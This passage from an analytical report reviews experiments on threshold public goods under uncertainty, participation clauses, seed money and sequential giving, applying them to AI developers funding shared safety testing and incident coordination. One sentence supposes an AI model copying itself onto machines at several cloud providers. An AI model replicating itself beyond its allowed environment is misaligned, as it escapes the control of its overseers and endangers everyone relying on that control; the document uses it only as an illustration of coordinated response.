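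With 13 equally likely thresholds, a group maximizes its expected payoff by giving €100, which yields a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Giving more isn't worthwhile, because players who have already given a lot have less left to protect. The average group with known probabilities gave €101, almost exactly the optimal amount, so the fall from €121 is not in itself a failure of cooperation. Self-interested, risk-neutral players would have given much less, since the only equilibrium totals are €0, €20 and €40.

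The harm from uncertainty is clearer in the variation between groups. With a known threshold, all ten groups' total contributions were within €6 of one another. The range was €64 with known probabilities and €92 with unknown ones. Players' initial proposals for the group total averaged between €122 and €124 in all three conditions, but under uncertainty the proposals did not predict well what the groups went on to give. Groups that began with high contributions tended to maintain them. Only 3 percent of players with a known threshold said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with a quarter of those with known probabilities and 40 percent of those with unknown ones.

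The evidence that ambiguity is worse than known probabilities is weaker than the averages suggest. The €18 gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, given ten groups in each condition and so much variation, and could easily have arisen by chance. When Dannenberg and colleagues held proposals and first-round contributions constant in a regression, the gap fell to €11 and was not statistically significant. That regression may understate the effect, because ambiguity could have lowered first-round contributions.

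### Experiments in which uncertainty mattered less

McBride tested the theory's less intuitive prediction, that wider uncertainty raises contributions when the good is valuable enough. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles played in groups of five, which a computer reshuffled after every round, and could not communicate. In each round, a student either kept a token or contributed it. If enough people contributed, everyone in the group received three tokens in some sessions and six in others.

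| Value of the good | Possible thresholds | Predicted contributors | Average contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 | 3 | 2.70 |
| 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3.48 |
| 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.49 |

Contributions moved in the predicted directions, but only slightly. The differences were a little larger from the eighth round on, when students had some experience: a fall from 2.67 to 2.30 contributors for the less valuable good, and a rise from 3.43 to 3.56 for the more valuable one. The predictions in the table assume that the players have coordinated on who will contribute, which is unlikely among strangers who cannot talk. If they instead randomize as the symmetric equilibrium requires, the predictions for the more valuable good become about 3.9, 4.2 and 5 contributors, so the number of contributors should still have risen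 by more than one.

Even these small effects are uncertain. McBride changed the range halfway through seven sessions, and contributions moved in the predicted direction in four of them and in the opposite direction in three. All the data for the less valuable good come from a single session with 25 students. McBride also counted every decision as a separate observation in the significance tests, although each student made up to 30, so the tests probably overstate how reliable the results are.

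Groups needed more contributors to offset a wider range of possible thresholds, but they gained hardly any, so the good became less likely to be provided. If the players chose independently of one another, groups would have obtained the six-token good about 82 percent of the time with a known threshold of three, 77 percent with a threshold between two and four, and 70 percent with a threshold between one and five.

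McBride also asked the students, before each decision, how likely it was that none, one, two, three or all four of the others would contribute, and paid them for accuracy. From these answers he calculated each student's perceived chance of being pivotal and compared it with the cost-value ratio. The students' choices matched the theoretical rule 65 percent of the time. A student who always contributed would have matched it 82 percent of the time. Students contributed in about 70 percent of the cases where the rule was to contribute and about 59 percent of the cases where the rule was not to. They were more likely to contribute when they thought their contribution might be pivotal, but the effect was much weaker than the theory requires.

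One comparison in these data suggests how a subsidy might affect contributions. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, a player has a 20 percent chance of being pivotal, whatever the others do. With this threshold, doubling the good's value from three tokens to six halved the cost-value ratio, as would a uniform subsidy covering half of each contribution. In theory, the number of contributors should have risen from none to five, but the share of students who contributed rose from 50 to 70 percent, which is one more contributor per group. With a known threshold, the same change added about 0.7 contributors per group. These figures are only a rough guide to what a subsidy might do, because the data for the lower value come from one session.

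Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport found in 2001 that the effect of uncertainty on contributions can depend on the average threshold. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's survey of earlier work, each player in a group of five could give up to five units. The threshold was either exactly 10, between 8 and 12, or between 6 and 14, and a second set of conditions varied it in the same way around 15. Contributions rose with uncertainty when the average was 10. McBride reports that they fell with uncertainty when the average was 15, but Barrett and Dannenberg list only the increase at 10, so the decrease was probably slight.

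Two other experiments found the opposite. Wit and Wilke (1998) used a game for groups of 100 with an average threshold of 900 units. Barrett and Dannenberg report that contributions were lower when the threshold lay between 400 and 1,400 than when it lay between 800 and 1,000, especially if players were also very unsure what others would do. They class it among experiments that gave participants false information about the game and their payoffs, which makes it weaker evidence about how people act when real money is at stake. According to McBride, Au (2004) also found lower contributions under wider uncertainty, in a game where players contributed one after another.

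### How far pivotality explains the results

These findings conflict much less once each condition is compared with the minimum chance of being pivotal needed to justify contributing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, an expensive chip had a net cost of €0.95 and might prevent a loss of €15, so it was worth buying if it had at least a 6.3 percent chance of being pivotal. In McBride's game, the required chance was 33 percent for the three-token good and 17 percent for the six-token good.

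| Experiment | Possible thresholds | Chance needed | Chance within the range | Predicted contributions | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 145 to 155 | 6.3% | 10% | 155 | 154 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 140 to 160 | 6.3% | 5% | 0 | 117 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 100 to 200 | 6.3% | 1% | 0 | 77 |
| McBride, 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 17% | 33% | 4 | 3.48 |
| McBride, 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 17% | 20% | 5 | 3.49 |
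| McBride, 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 33% | 20% | 0 | 2.50 |

McBride's widest range did not reduce contributions for the six-token good because it was still on the favourable side of the line. Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 140 to 160 was narrower relative to its average, but it was on the unfavourable side. The effect of uncertainty depends on the width of the range relative to the stakes, so a finding that uncertainty is harmful in one game is weak evidence about another with different payoffs. Wit and Wilke's wider range was five times as wide as their narrower one, and whether that increase crossed the line depends on what the good was worth.

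The result of Suleiman and colleagues is harder to explain this way, since a unit within the range from 6 to 14 is as likely to be pivotal as one within the range from 11 to 19. The explanation may be that groups tend to give a certain amount regardless of the threshold. Suppose a group tends to give about 12 of its 25 units. If the threshold is known to be 10, the last two units are wasted, but if it could be as high as 14, they might be pivotal. If the threshold is known to be 15, the group has a strong reason to give three more units, and widening the range weakens that reason. This would produce the observed pattern, though other explanations could too.

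The theory is most clearly wrong when it predicts that players will contribute nothing. Some of the contributions above that prediction in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments were unrelated to the threshold. A player who contributed all ten cheap chips lost €0.50 on balance, while the other nine players gained €4.50 in total. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, 36 percent of players contributed exactly ten chips, and a third of the players in that condition said they had done so as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. People often make similar small sacrifices in ordinary public goods games.

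Cheap chips cannot account for all of it. A group can supply at most 100 of them, so the groups with a range of 140 to 160 must have bought at least 17 expensive chips on average, all of which were wasted. A third of the players in that condition gave 16 chips, their full share, and many of them presumably trusted, wrongly, that others would do the same. In McBride's game, half the students contributed to the three-token good under the widest range, although a self-interested student never would have.

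McBride's students also gave too little when the theory called for everyone to give, so their contributions varied less than predicted. Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave very close to the full amount on the favourable side of the line. They could exchange proposals and pledges, which probably helped them settle on the better equilibrium, whereas McBride's students had to guess what others would do. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of communication.

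### What the experiments leave open

Nearly all the participants were students, and the three experiments with the largest effects took place in the same Magdeburg laboratory, with Dannenberg as a co-author on all three. Participants could gain or lose tens of euros at most. A company deciding whether to join a consortium has far more at stake and more time to think. It also has to answer to its owners, which might make it less willing to contribute when contributing isn't profitable.

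The players in each game knew that they all had the same budget, costs and interest in the good, so they could easily see what a fair share was. Developers of AI systems differ greatly in size and would probably value a testing facility differently. They would first have to agree on how to divide the cost, so a known threshold might not lead to the high success rates seen in Magdeburg.

These experiments show when a group is likely to need help, but none of them tested a targeted subsidy, such as offering some players more than others for contributing or paying extra for early contributions.

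In the Magdeburg experiments, players contributed to avoid losing money. That is closer to a shared danger, such as an accident that would harm every developer, than to a facility that would mainly save its users money. The students in McBride's study played for a gain and responded much less to the width of the range. But they also played in smaller groups, over many rounds and without communicating, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether people react differently to uncertainty when trying to prevent a loss.

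## Reducing the uncertainty or agreeing on a fixed target

A group that doesn't know how many contributions a good needs may still be able to get it without a subsidy. The group can learn more about the threshold, or its members can sign an agreement that takes effect only when a stated number of contributors have joined, which gives them a known number to reach.

### Narrowing the range

Better information helps only if it narrows the range enough. In Barrett and Dannenberg's Magdeburg game, a self-interested player would still buy no expensive chips if information cut the range from 100 chips to 20, because the range would be wider than the dividing line of 15.8 chips.

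The Magdeburg students faced the same threshold range throughout the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when players get better information halfway through. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play the ten-round game that Dannenberg and colleagues had used to study ambiguity. Each of the six players in a group started with $40 and lost 90 percent of their remaining money if the group missed the threshold.

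In three of the four conditions, players began knowing only that the threshold was equally likely to be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that the range had narrowed. The average threshold stayed at $120.

| Condition | Final range | Predicted if self-interested | Mean group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
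|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $120 | $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| No warning | $0 to $240 | $11 | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| Wide warning | $84 to $156 | $99 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $108 to $132 | $125 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The narrow warning raised contributions, which jumped in the sixth round and were significantly higher over the second half of the game than in groups without a warning. The improvement in the chance of avoiding the loss, from 42 to 61 percent, is less certain, because with ten groups in each condition a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

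The wide warning removed 70 percent of the uncertainty but left groups no better off. It ruled out low thresholds as well as high ones, so a group had to give about $114 to have the same chance of success as it had with $101 before. Players had little self-interested reason to make up the difference, since they were already giving more than the $99 that the model predicts for the new range.

In practice, better information, such as a survey of what a testing facility needs, would sometimes show that the threshold is low and that the group could meet it easily. The warnings in this experiment always centred on $120, so the experiment isolates the effect of precision.

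Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 that would have ruled out the loss, although this required $22 from each player. Hurlstone and colleagues find this worrying, but it is what we would expect from self-interested players. If all six players gave $22, each would be certain to keep $18. A player who gave $20 instead would have a 92 percent chance of keeping $20 and would otherwise keep $2, for an average of about $18.50. The range would have to be narrower than roughly $18 to remove this temptation, and the narrow warning left it at $24.

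### When the threshold is higher than expected

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes a follow-up experiment with similar rules. In it, 750 people played online in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six conditions, and each player started with 40 tokens. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was much higher. Others faced a high threshold from the start.

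| Threshold in rounds 1 to 5 | Threshold in rounds 6 to 10 | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 145 to 155 | 36% |

Both warnings raised contributions sharply in the second half. At least 90 percent of warned groups gave 100 tokens or more, compared with 80 percent of groups that faced a range of 50 to 150 throughout. But warned groups were not reliably more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start.

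They had very little time left, since five players could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 60 by halfway needed to give 90 more to reach 150. A sponsor who commissions a cost study after fundraising has begun could run into the same difficulty.

Knowing the threshold also helped less when the threshold was high. Every group with a known threshold of 100 met it, but only 64 percent of groups with a threshold of 150 did. With a threshold of 150, a player who gave an equal share kept 10 tokens if the group succeeded, while one who gave nothing kept 4 if it failed. With a threshold of 100, these amounts were 20 and 4. A precise estimate of the threshold may therefore not be enough for a good that would take most of what its contributors have.

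How precisely a warning must locate the threshold depends on what contributors stand to lose. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that it must be accurate to within about 10 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to other cases. In their first experiment, the narrow warning was accurate to within 10 percent of the average threshold. In their second, the less precise warning was that accurate, and the more precise one was accurate to within about 3 percent.

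In the second experiment, the pledges players made at the start were poor predictors of what their groups eventually gave, but pledges made halfway through were generally good ones. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries should submit new climate commitments after a warning. A sponsor could likewise ask for new pledges after publishing a better cost estimate.

### Who has the information

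Players in these experiments all received the same news at the same time. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) instead let players acquire private signals about an uncertain threshold. This raised the provision rate by 12 percentage points, and only the players who acquired signals benefited. When players could see whether their partner had acquired a signal, provision rose by another 11 points, mainly in pairs where both had. Knowing that a partner is informed seems to help in itself, which is a reason to publish a cost study instead of circulating it privately.

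Guilfoos, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Social learning and communication with threshold uncertainty*, studied conversation rather than better information about the threshold. In a game with a shared harm, they varied how uncertain the threshold was and let some groups talk freely, while others received written advice from earlier players. Talking significantly raised a group's probability of reaching the best equilibrium, and written advice raised it moderately. Repeated conversation helped even when the threshold was uncertain.

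The Magdeburg players had far less opportunity to persuade each other, because they exchanged one set of numbers before a single decision. But Guilfoos and colleagues used a coordination game, where the better outcome was already an equilibrium and players only had to settle on it, so their result doesn't show that talk can sustain contributions when every player would gain by withholding them.

### Agreements that need a minimum number of members

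An agreement with a minimum-participation clause binds nobody until a stated number of parties have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined.

Such a clause can make contributors pivotal even if they learn nothing about the natural threshold. Suppose again that the testing facility, worth $10 million to each of the five developers, is equally likely to need two, three, four or five payments of $3 million. Without an agreement, each payment has at most a 25 percent chance of being pivotal, and nobody pays.

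Now suppose the five developers can sign a contract under which each pays $3 million, but only if all of them sign. If one developer refuses, nobody pays and there is no facility. If it signs along with the other four, the facility is certain to open and that developer gains $7 million.

In the notation used earlier, a developer acting alone contributes only if f(C), the probability that the threshold is exactly C, is at least c/v. Under a clause that requires k members, the developer signs if F(k), the probability that the threshold is k or lower, is at least c/v. F(k) is the sum of f(k) and the probabilities of all lower thresholds, so this condition is never harder to meet and is often much easier.

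The result depends heavily on the number in the clause. The gains below are in millions of dollars.

| Minimum number of members | Developers that sign | Chance that the facility opens | Expected gain to each member | Expected gain to each outsider | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 75% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 7 | – | 35 |

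If the minimum is too low, the agreement can take effect and still fail to produce the good. More developers won't join later to make up the shortfall, because once the minimum is met, another payment again has only a 25 percent chance of being pivotal. Membership therefore stays at the minimum. With a minimum of two, the facility would be so unlikely to open that nobody would sign.

A high minimum wastes money when the good turns out to need less. The facility needs 3.5 payments on average, so collecting five costs about $4.5 million more than necessary on average. A high minimum also lets any one developer block the agreement or demand better terms for signing. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of being unable to sign, perhaps for legal reasons, but would still benefit from the facility. All five can then sign 59 percent of the time, and at least four can sign 92 percent of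 the time. The total expected gain is about $20.7 million with a minimum of five and $23.4 million with a minimum of four, if the developers can settle who stays out.

The members must also be willing to let the agreement fail. A developer that expected the other four to go ahead under a new contract would refuse to sign the original one, because a 75 percent chance of using the facility for free is worth $7.5 million, while membership is worth only $7 million.

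Making it less attractive to stay out can also bring in members beyond the minimum. Hurlstone and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer and threatens to restrict trade in the controlled substances between members and non-members. If the minimum is four members, an access fee of about $0.7 million, charged to an outsider only if the facility opens, would persuade the fifth developer to join.

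### What experiments suggest about fixed targets

The broken pledges in Magdeburg showed that an agreed target achieves little if nothing binds players to it. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, a contract binding all ten players to give 20 chips each would have left each player €14 better off than if nobody had contributed.

A binding clause would give contributors a known threshold and ensure that they paid nothing if too few of them joined, but it would not guarantee success. In the online experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, more than a third of groups missed a known threshold of 150 tokens, and some of Spiller and Bolle's players withheld their contributions even when everyone had to contribute for the good to be provided. Players in both experiments stood to lose what they had given if others gave too little, so a clause that removed this risk might do better.

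Contributors could also break a large target into stages. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke in which some groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through a ten-round game with a known final threshold. Contributions peaked around the middle, fell sharply and then rose again. Groups with the intermediate target were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold.

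### A registry of response plans

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Several of these companies publish policies specifying which capabilities would trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha argues that the policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Preparing to coordinate is costly for those who do it and benefits everyone else, so there is too little of it.

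In support, Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that cooperation collapses under uncertainty, and applies it to uncertainty about either where a dangerous threshold lies or what would happen if it were crossed. The proposed explanation is that actors who are unsure how others will respond stop expecting coordinated action, and so invest too little themselves.

The experiments don't support the claim about consequences, because all ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss succeeded. The experiments also didn't vary what players could learn about each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, describe the same exchange of proposals and pledges in every condition. Players who pledged more tended to give more when they knew the threshold, but pledges and contributions were not significantly related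 when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a condition with no threshold, in which chips only returned a small amount to everyone. Groups gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 under the wide range and 151 with a known threshold. Without a threshold, 33 percent of players gave as much as they had pledged, and under the wide range only 18 percent did. In both conditions, most players gave either nothing or exactly ten chips. A very uncertain threshold made the game much like an ordinary public goods game.

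Certainty about the other players' contributions would not have solved this problem. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, a player who knew that the other nine would each give 16 could still expect to earn more by giving only 10. Trust did fall as the range widened, but the players had good reason for this, because each of them could gain by breaking their pledge.

Mengesha's explanation fits better where contributing is worthwhile if others do the same. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares a good that depends on total contributions with one that depends on the lowest contribution. Uncertainty about the threshold was particularly harmful in the second case, where other players can't compensate for one person who gives too little. Non-binding pledges helped in both cases, but more in the second. Responding to an AI incident can resemble the second case. If a model has copied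 itself onto machines at several cloud providers, one provider that fails to act can undo the work of the others.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to improve coordination. A public authority would maintain a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans specifying what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. The minimum version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

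Such a registry could help organizations that already want to cooperate but have incompatible plans, or that each assume another will take the lead. Exercises could also show how many organizations a response needs, which would narrow the range of possible thresholds. But if the range remained too wide, publishing the plans would not give anyone a reason to carry them out.

Mengesha suggests that transparency alone may substantially improve coordination, but the proposal also includes bonds that organizations would forfeit if they broke their promises. Bonds address the incentive problem directly. In the Magdeburg game with a range of 100 to 200, a forfeit of just over €0.80 for each expensive chip withheld would make it worth keeping a promise. The same range would require a subsidy of about the same size, but a bond costs the public nothing if players keep their word.

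But a bond can enforce only what an organization has promised, and the risk of losing the bond gives the organization a reason to promise less. Mengesha would counter this by rewarding better plans with access to public computing resources, eligibility for government contracts or lighter regulation. These rewards are effectively subsidies, and Mengesha acknowledges that an organization might collect them for an impressive plan that it can't or doesn't intend to carry out.

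Plans could also depend on what other organizations do. Five developers might each promise to lend staff to an emergency team if the other four made the same promise. If the promises were binding, they would work like a minimum-participation clause. But conditions can also weaken a commitment. Mengesha cites a provision that would let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards.

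## What early contributions do to later ones

When one developer contributes early, visibly and irrevocably, later contributions may become more likely to be pivotal, which gives other developers a reason to join, or less likely, which gives them a reason to stay out. Which effect occurs depends mainly on whether each further contribution raises the chance of provision by more or less than the one before it.

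### Four developers in a queue

Suppose four developers can each contribute to a shared good at a cost of 1, and the good is worth 3 to each of them. The threshold is uncertain, so every contribution raises the probability of provision. Each contribution can raise it by more than the one before (rising increments) or by less (falling increments). The table gives an example of both and shows what each contribution is worth to the developer that makes it.

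| Number of contributors | Rising: chance of provision | Rising: worth of the latest contribution | Falling: chance of provision | Falling: worth of the latest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.2 | 100% | 0.3 |

As a group, the developers do best in both cases if all four contribute, which leaves each of them with 2.

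If the increments are rising and all four developers decide at once, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which nobody contributes and one in which everyone does. A developer that expects nobody else to contribute would spend 1 to gain 0.3, so it doesn't contribute. If it expects all the others to contribute, it would spend 1 to gain 1.2, so it contributes too. A developer that thinks each of the others will contribute independently with the same probability should contribute only if that probability is at least 78 percent.

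If the developers instead move in a known order and each sees the earlier moves, we can work out their choices by backward induction, starting with the last move. The fourth developer contributes if and only if the other three have. The third knows this, so if it sees two contributions, it expects to get 2 by contributing, because the fourth will follow. If it stays out, so will the fourth, leaving a 30 percent chance of the good, which is worth 0.9. The second developer, seeing one contribution, gets 2 by contributing and 0.3 by staying out, while the first gets 2 or nothing. All four therefore contribute, and the good is certain to be provided without any subsidy.

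The first developer can contribute without being sure that the others will follow. Any of the others might fail to contribute even when it would profit from doing so, perhaps because its board refuses. If these failures are independent and visible to the developers still to move, the first developer should contribute as long as each of the others has less than about a 49 percent chance of failing. It would need much more confidence in them if all the developers moved at once.

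With falling increments, by contrast, only the last of the four developers contributes. The fourth contributes only if nobody else has, so the third can keep its money and still have a 40 percent chance of the good. That chance is worth 1.2 to the third, whereas contributing would leave it with 0.2. The first and second reason the same way. If a sponsor persuaded the first to contribute publicly, the fourth would no longer contribute, and the chance of provision would still be 40 percent.

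A known threshold combines the two patterns. In the earlier example, the testing facility needed four payments of $3 million from five developers. If the developers move one at a time, the first keeps its money, because the remaining four are then all pivotal and will pay. The order of moves therefore determines who free rides, which the simultaneous game leaves undetermined.

### Moving first to leave the cost to others

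Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* analyses the case in which contributors can give any amount and there is no threshold. The following example illustrates the analysis with invented figures. Two labs can buy units of shared testing at a cost of 1 each. When there are G units in total, the marginal value of testing is 10/G per unit to lab A and 8/G to lab B, so A alone would buy 10 units and B alone would buy 8.

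If the labs choose at the same time, A buys 10 units and B buys none. The result is the same if B moves first. But if A, the keener lab, moves first and buys nothing, B will buy 8. A loses benefits worth about 2.2 because there is less testing, but it saves 10. Moving first therefore lets A free ride, and the total falls from 10 units to 8.

Varian shows more generally that the total is the same as with simultaneous giving if the contributor who values the good least goes first, and may be lower if the one who values it most goes first. In the example, A would buy its preferred amount even when moving first if its benefits were more than about 2.7 times B's. Varian also finds that if the two could bid to go first, the one who values the good less would win. Here, going first is worth about 9.8 to B and 7.8 to A, so B would win and the total would stay at 10.

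This works only if A cannot give again later. If A could supply B's 8 units itself, B would expect it to do so and would buy nothing. *Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) points out that without a commitment not to give again, the predicted total is the same in either order.

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, had pairs of people play a version of Varian's model. With one set of payoffs, pairs gave less in total when they contributed in turn than when they contributed at the same time, as predicted, but first movers didn't gain the predicted advantage. According to an earlier version of the paper, this was because second movers sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than was best for themselves, which led first movers to give more than they otherwise would have.

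### Paying in instalments

Contributors to a large project often pay several times. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying towards a project that is worth nothing until it is complete. The partners cannot recover what they have paid, and the benefit is worth less the later it arrives.

Suppose two developers take turns contributing to a facility that would give each of them $10 million, and each turn's delay reduces that benefit by 5 percent. If only $0.5 million is missing, the developer whose turn it is will pay it, since it would lose just as much by waiting for the other to pay. If slightly more is missing, it pays enough to bring the gap down to $0.5 million and lets the other finish. Working backwards gives a series of payments, each smaller than $1 million. Whoever starts the series ends up no better off than if it had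 paid for the whole facility at once. Neither developer will therefore start a $12 million facility, even though together they would gain $20 million from it.

Money a developer has already spent no longer affects what it will do next, so paying early weakens its position. The four developers in the queue avoided this problem because each had only one chance to pay. A refund also solves it. *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty* (Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta, 2022) cites Admati and Perry as showing that the only equilibrium of a threshold game is efficient when contributors get all their money back if the project fails.

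Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about instalments. In their model, everyone can contribute in every period and sees the running total, and the project may yield some benefit before it is complete. If contributors have similar preferences, enough time and enough patience, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project, even in some cases where nobody would give anything in a single round.

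Suppose two developers could fund $12 million of shared testing. Every dollar spent brings each of them 60 cents in benefits, and completing the programme brings each another $0.3 million. If each must pay $6 million at once, a developer that refuses saves $6 million and loses only $3.9 million in benefits, so neither pays. Suppose instead that each pays in twelve monthly instalments of $0.5 million, and both stop for good if the total falls behind schedule. A developer that skips an instalment gets $0.3 million in benefits from the other's payment that month and nothing afterwards. In any month, a developer that keeps paying can expect to gain at least $0.4 million by the end, net of its remaining payments, so both pay every instalment.

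Each developer pays because the other's future payments depend on its doing so, and neither ever risks more than one instalment. But paying nothing from the start is also an equilibrium, so agreeing on a schedule helps only if each developer believes that the other will stick to it.

### Seed money

Charities often raise a large gift privately and announce it when they open a campaign to the public. *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 1998) explains this practice with fixed costs, where a project delivers nothing until donations reach some minimum. If no donor would cover the minimum alone, it is an equilibrium for nobody to give. An early gift can eliminate that equilibrium by reducing the amount still needed to a level that one donor would cover.

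The $12 million facility is worth $10 million to each developer. If developers could give any amount, a public seed of slightly more than $2 million would be enough, because one developer would then rather fill the remaining gap than go without the facility. If no developer could give more than $3 million, the seed would have to be at least $9 million. A small seed therefore works only when a single contributor can afford to cover most of the remaining cost.

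In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested seed money in a real fundraising campaign. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida to raise money for a new environmental policy centre, which needed computers costing $3,000 each. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to fund one computer. They told each group what share of the cost was already covered, and promised half the groups a refund if the campaign fell short.

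| Seed | Still to raise | Households that gave | Average gift | Raised without refund offer | Raised with refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Raising the seed from 10 to 67 percent increased total gifts from $581 to $3,260. The groups were random, so the difference in the letters probably caused the increase. For each computer, the larger seed cost whoever supplied it $1,700 more and brought in about $1,340 more in gifts. But only the groups with the largest seed reached their targets.

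The results don't fit Andreoni's explanation very well. In his model, giving should jump from nothing to the full amount once the seed is large enough, but actual giving rose gradually. Seed money also worked about as well when the letter promised a refund. List and Lucking-Reiley note that a refund should already rule out the equilibrium in which nobody gives, so adding seed money should have no effect. They suggest that donors may instead have taken a large seed as a sign that the centre was worth supporting, or as a guide to how much to give.

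Bracha and colleagues tested the role of fixed costs directly in a laboratory game with reshuffled pairs of students. Each student could buy up to ten units of a public good, and each unit returned 50 cents to each member of the pair. The first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four cost 70 cents and the last three cost $1.10. In some sessions the good returned nothing unless the pair bought at least six units, and in others the minimum was eight. One student always decided first, but the second saw that choice only in the sequential sessions.

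When the good required at least eight units, pairs of students provided it 76 percent of the time if the second student could see the first contribution and 40 percent of the time if not. Students contributed about the same amount on average in both cases, so the higher success rate came from better coordination. Their earnings rose by about $1.20 per round, or 27 percent.

When the minimum was six units, showing the second student the first's contribution did not help. Pairs provided the good more than 80 percent of the time either way, and students who could not see their partner's choice gave almost one unit more on average. Many of them bought all six units themselves to be safe. With no minimum, average contributions rose from 2.87 to 3.54 units when the second student could see the first's choice, although the theory predicted three units either way.

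The benefit of an early contribution in this experiment therefore depended on how likely people were to fail without it. The evidence for the eight-unit minimum is weaker than the number of decisions suggests, because it comes from 56 students in four sessions, and students in the same session played with each other repeatedly.

A small first contribution was risky. When the pair needed at least eight units, a self-interested first mover would buy two and leave six to their partner. This was the most common outcome, and first movers earned about $1 more per round than second movers. But when the first mover bought only two units, the pair failed about 20 percent of the time. When the minimum was six and the first mover bought one, the pair failed about 40 percent of the time. Some second movers preferred losing the good to paying nearly all of its cost.

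### Unknown deadlines and unknown places in the queue

In most of these games, contributors know which round will be the last. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2020) studied groups that didn't know this but had to reach a known target to avoid a probable loss. The uncertainty led players to give more in the early rounds, presumably because anyone who waited might find that the game was over. Their contributions also depended more on what others had just given, and were less equal. But groups still seemed to succeed less often when the deadline was very uncertain, so hiding the deadline may not help a campaign.

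People may also not know how many others will decide after them. Gallice and Monzón show in theory that this uncertainty can sustain contributions in a game without a threshold. Suppose four players decide in turn whether to give 1 or nothing, and the total is tripled and shared equally. A gift returns only 0.75 to the giver, but each player contributes unless they see that someone before them has not.

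If the players know their positions in the sequence, the last one does better by withholding. After three others have given, it ends up with 2.25 if it withholds and 2 if it gives. The third player therefore has no reason to set an example, and the same logic applies to each earlier player.

Now suppose each player sees only the two moves before its own and doesn't know its place in the order. A player who sees two gifts could be third or fourth. Withholding would earn it 2.25 if it is fourth, but only 1.5 if it is third, because the last player would then withhold too. The average, 1.875, is less than the 2 it can get by giving, so it gives, and so does everyone else.

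Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, tested how giving changes with what players know about their place in the order and about earlier moves. The 96 participants, mostly students at Lancaster University, played ten rounds in new groups of four, and in each round they either gave ten tokens or kept them. They gave 5.8 tokens on average when they knew their place and saw the two moves before theirs. When they did not know their place, they gave 6.8 if they saw the previous two moves and 7.2 if they saw only the previous one.

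Hiding the order therefore helped, though probably not mainly for the reason in the theory. Only about a quarter of the participants behaved as the model predicts. Most of the others either gave regardless of what they saw or gave if at least one of the players they could see had given.

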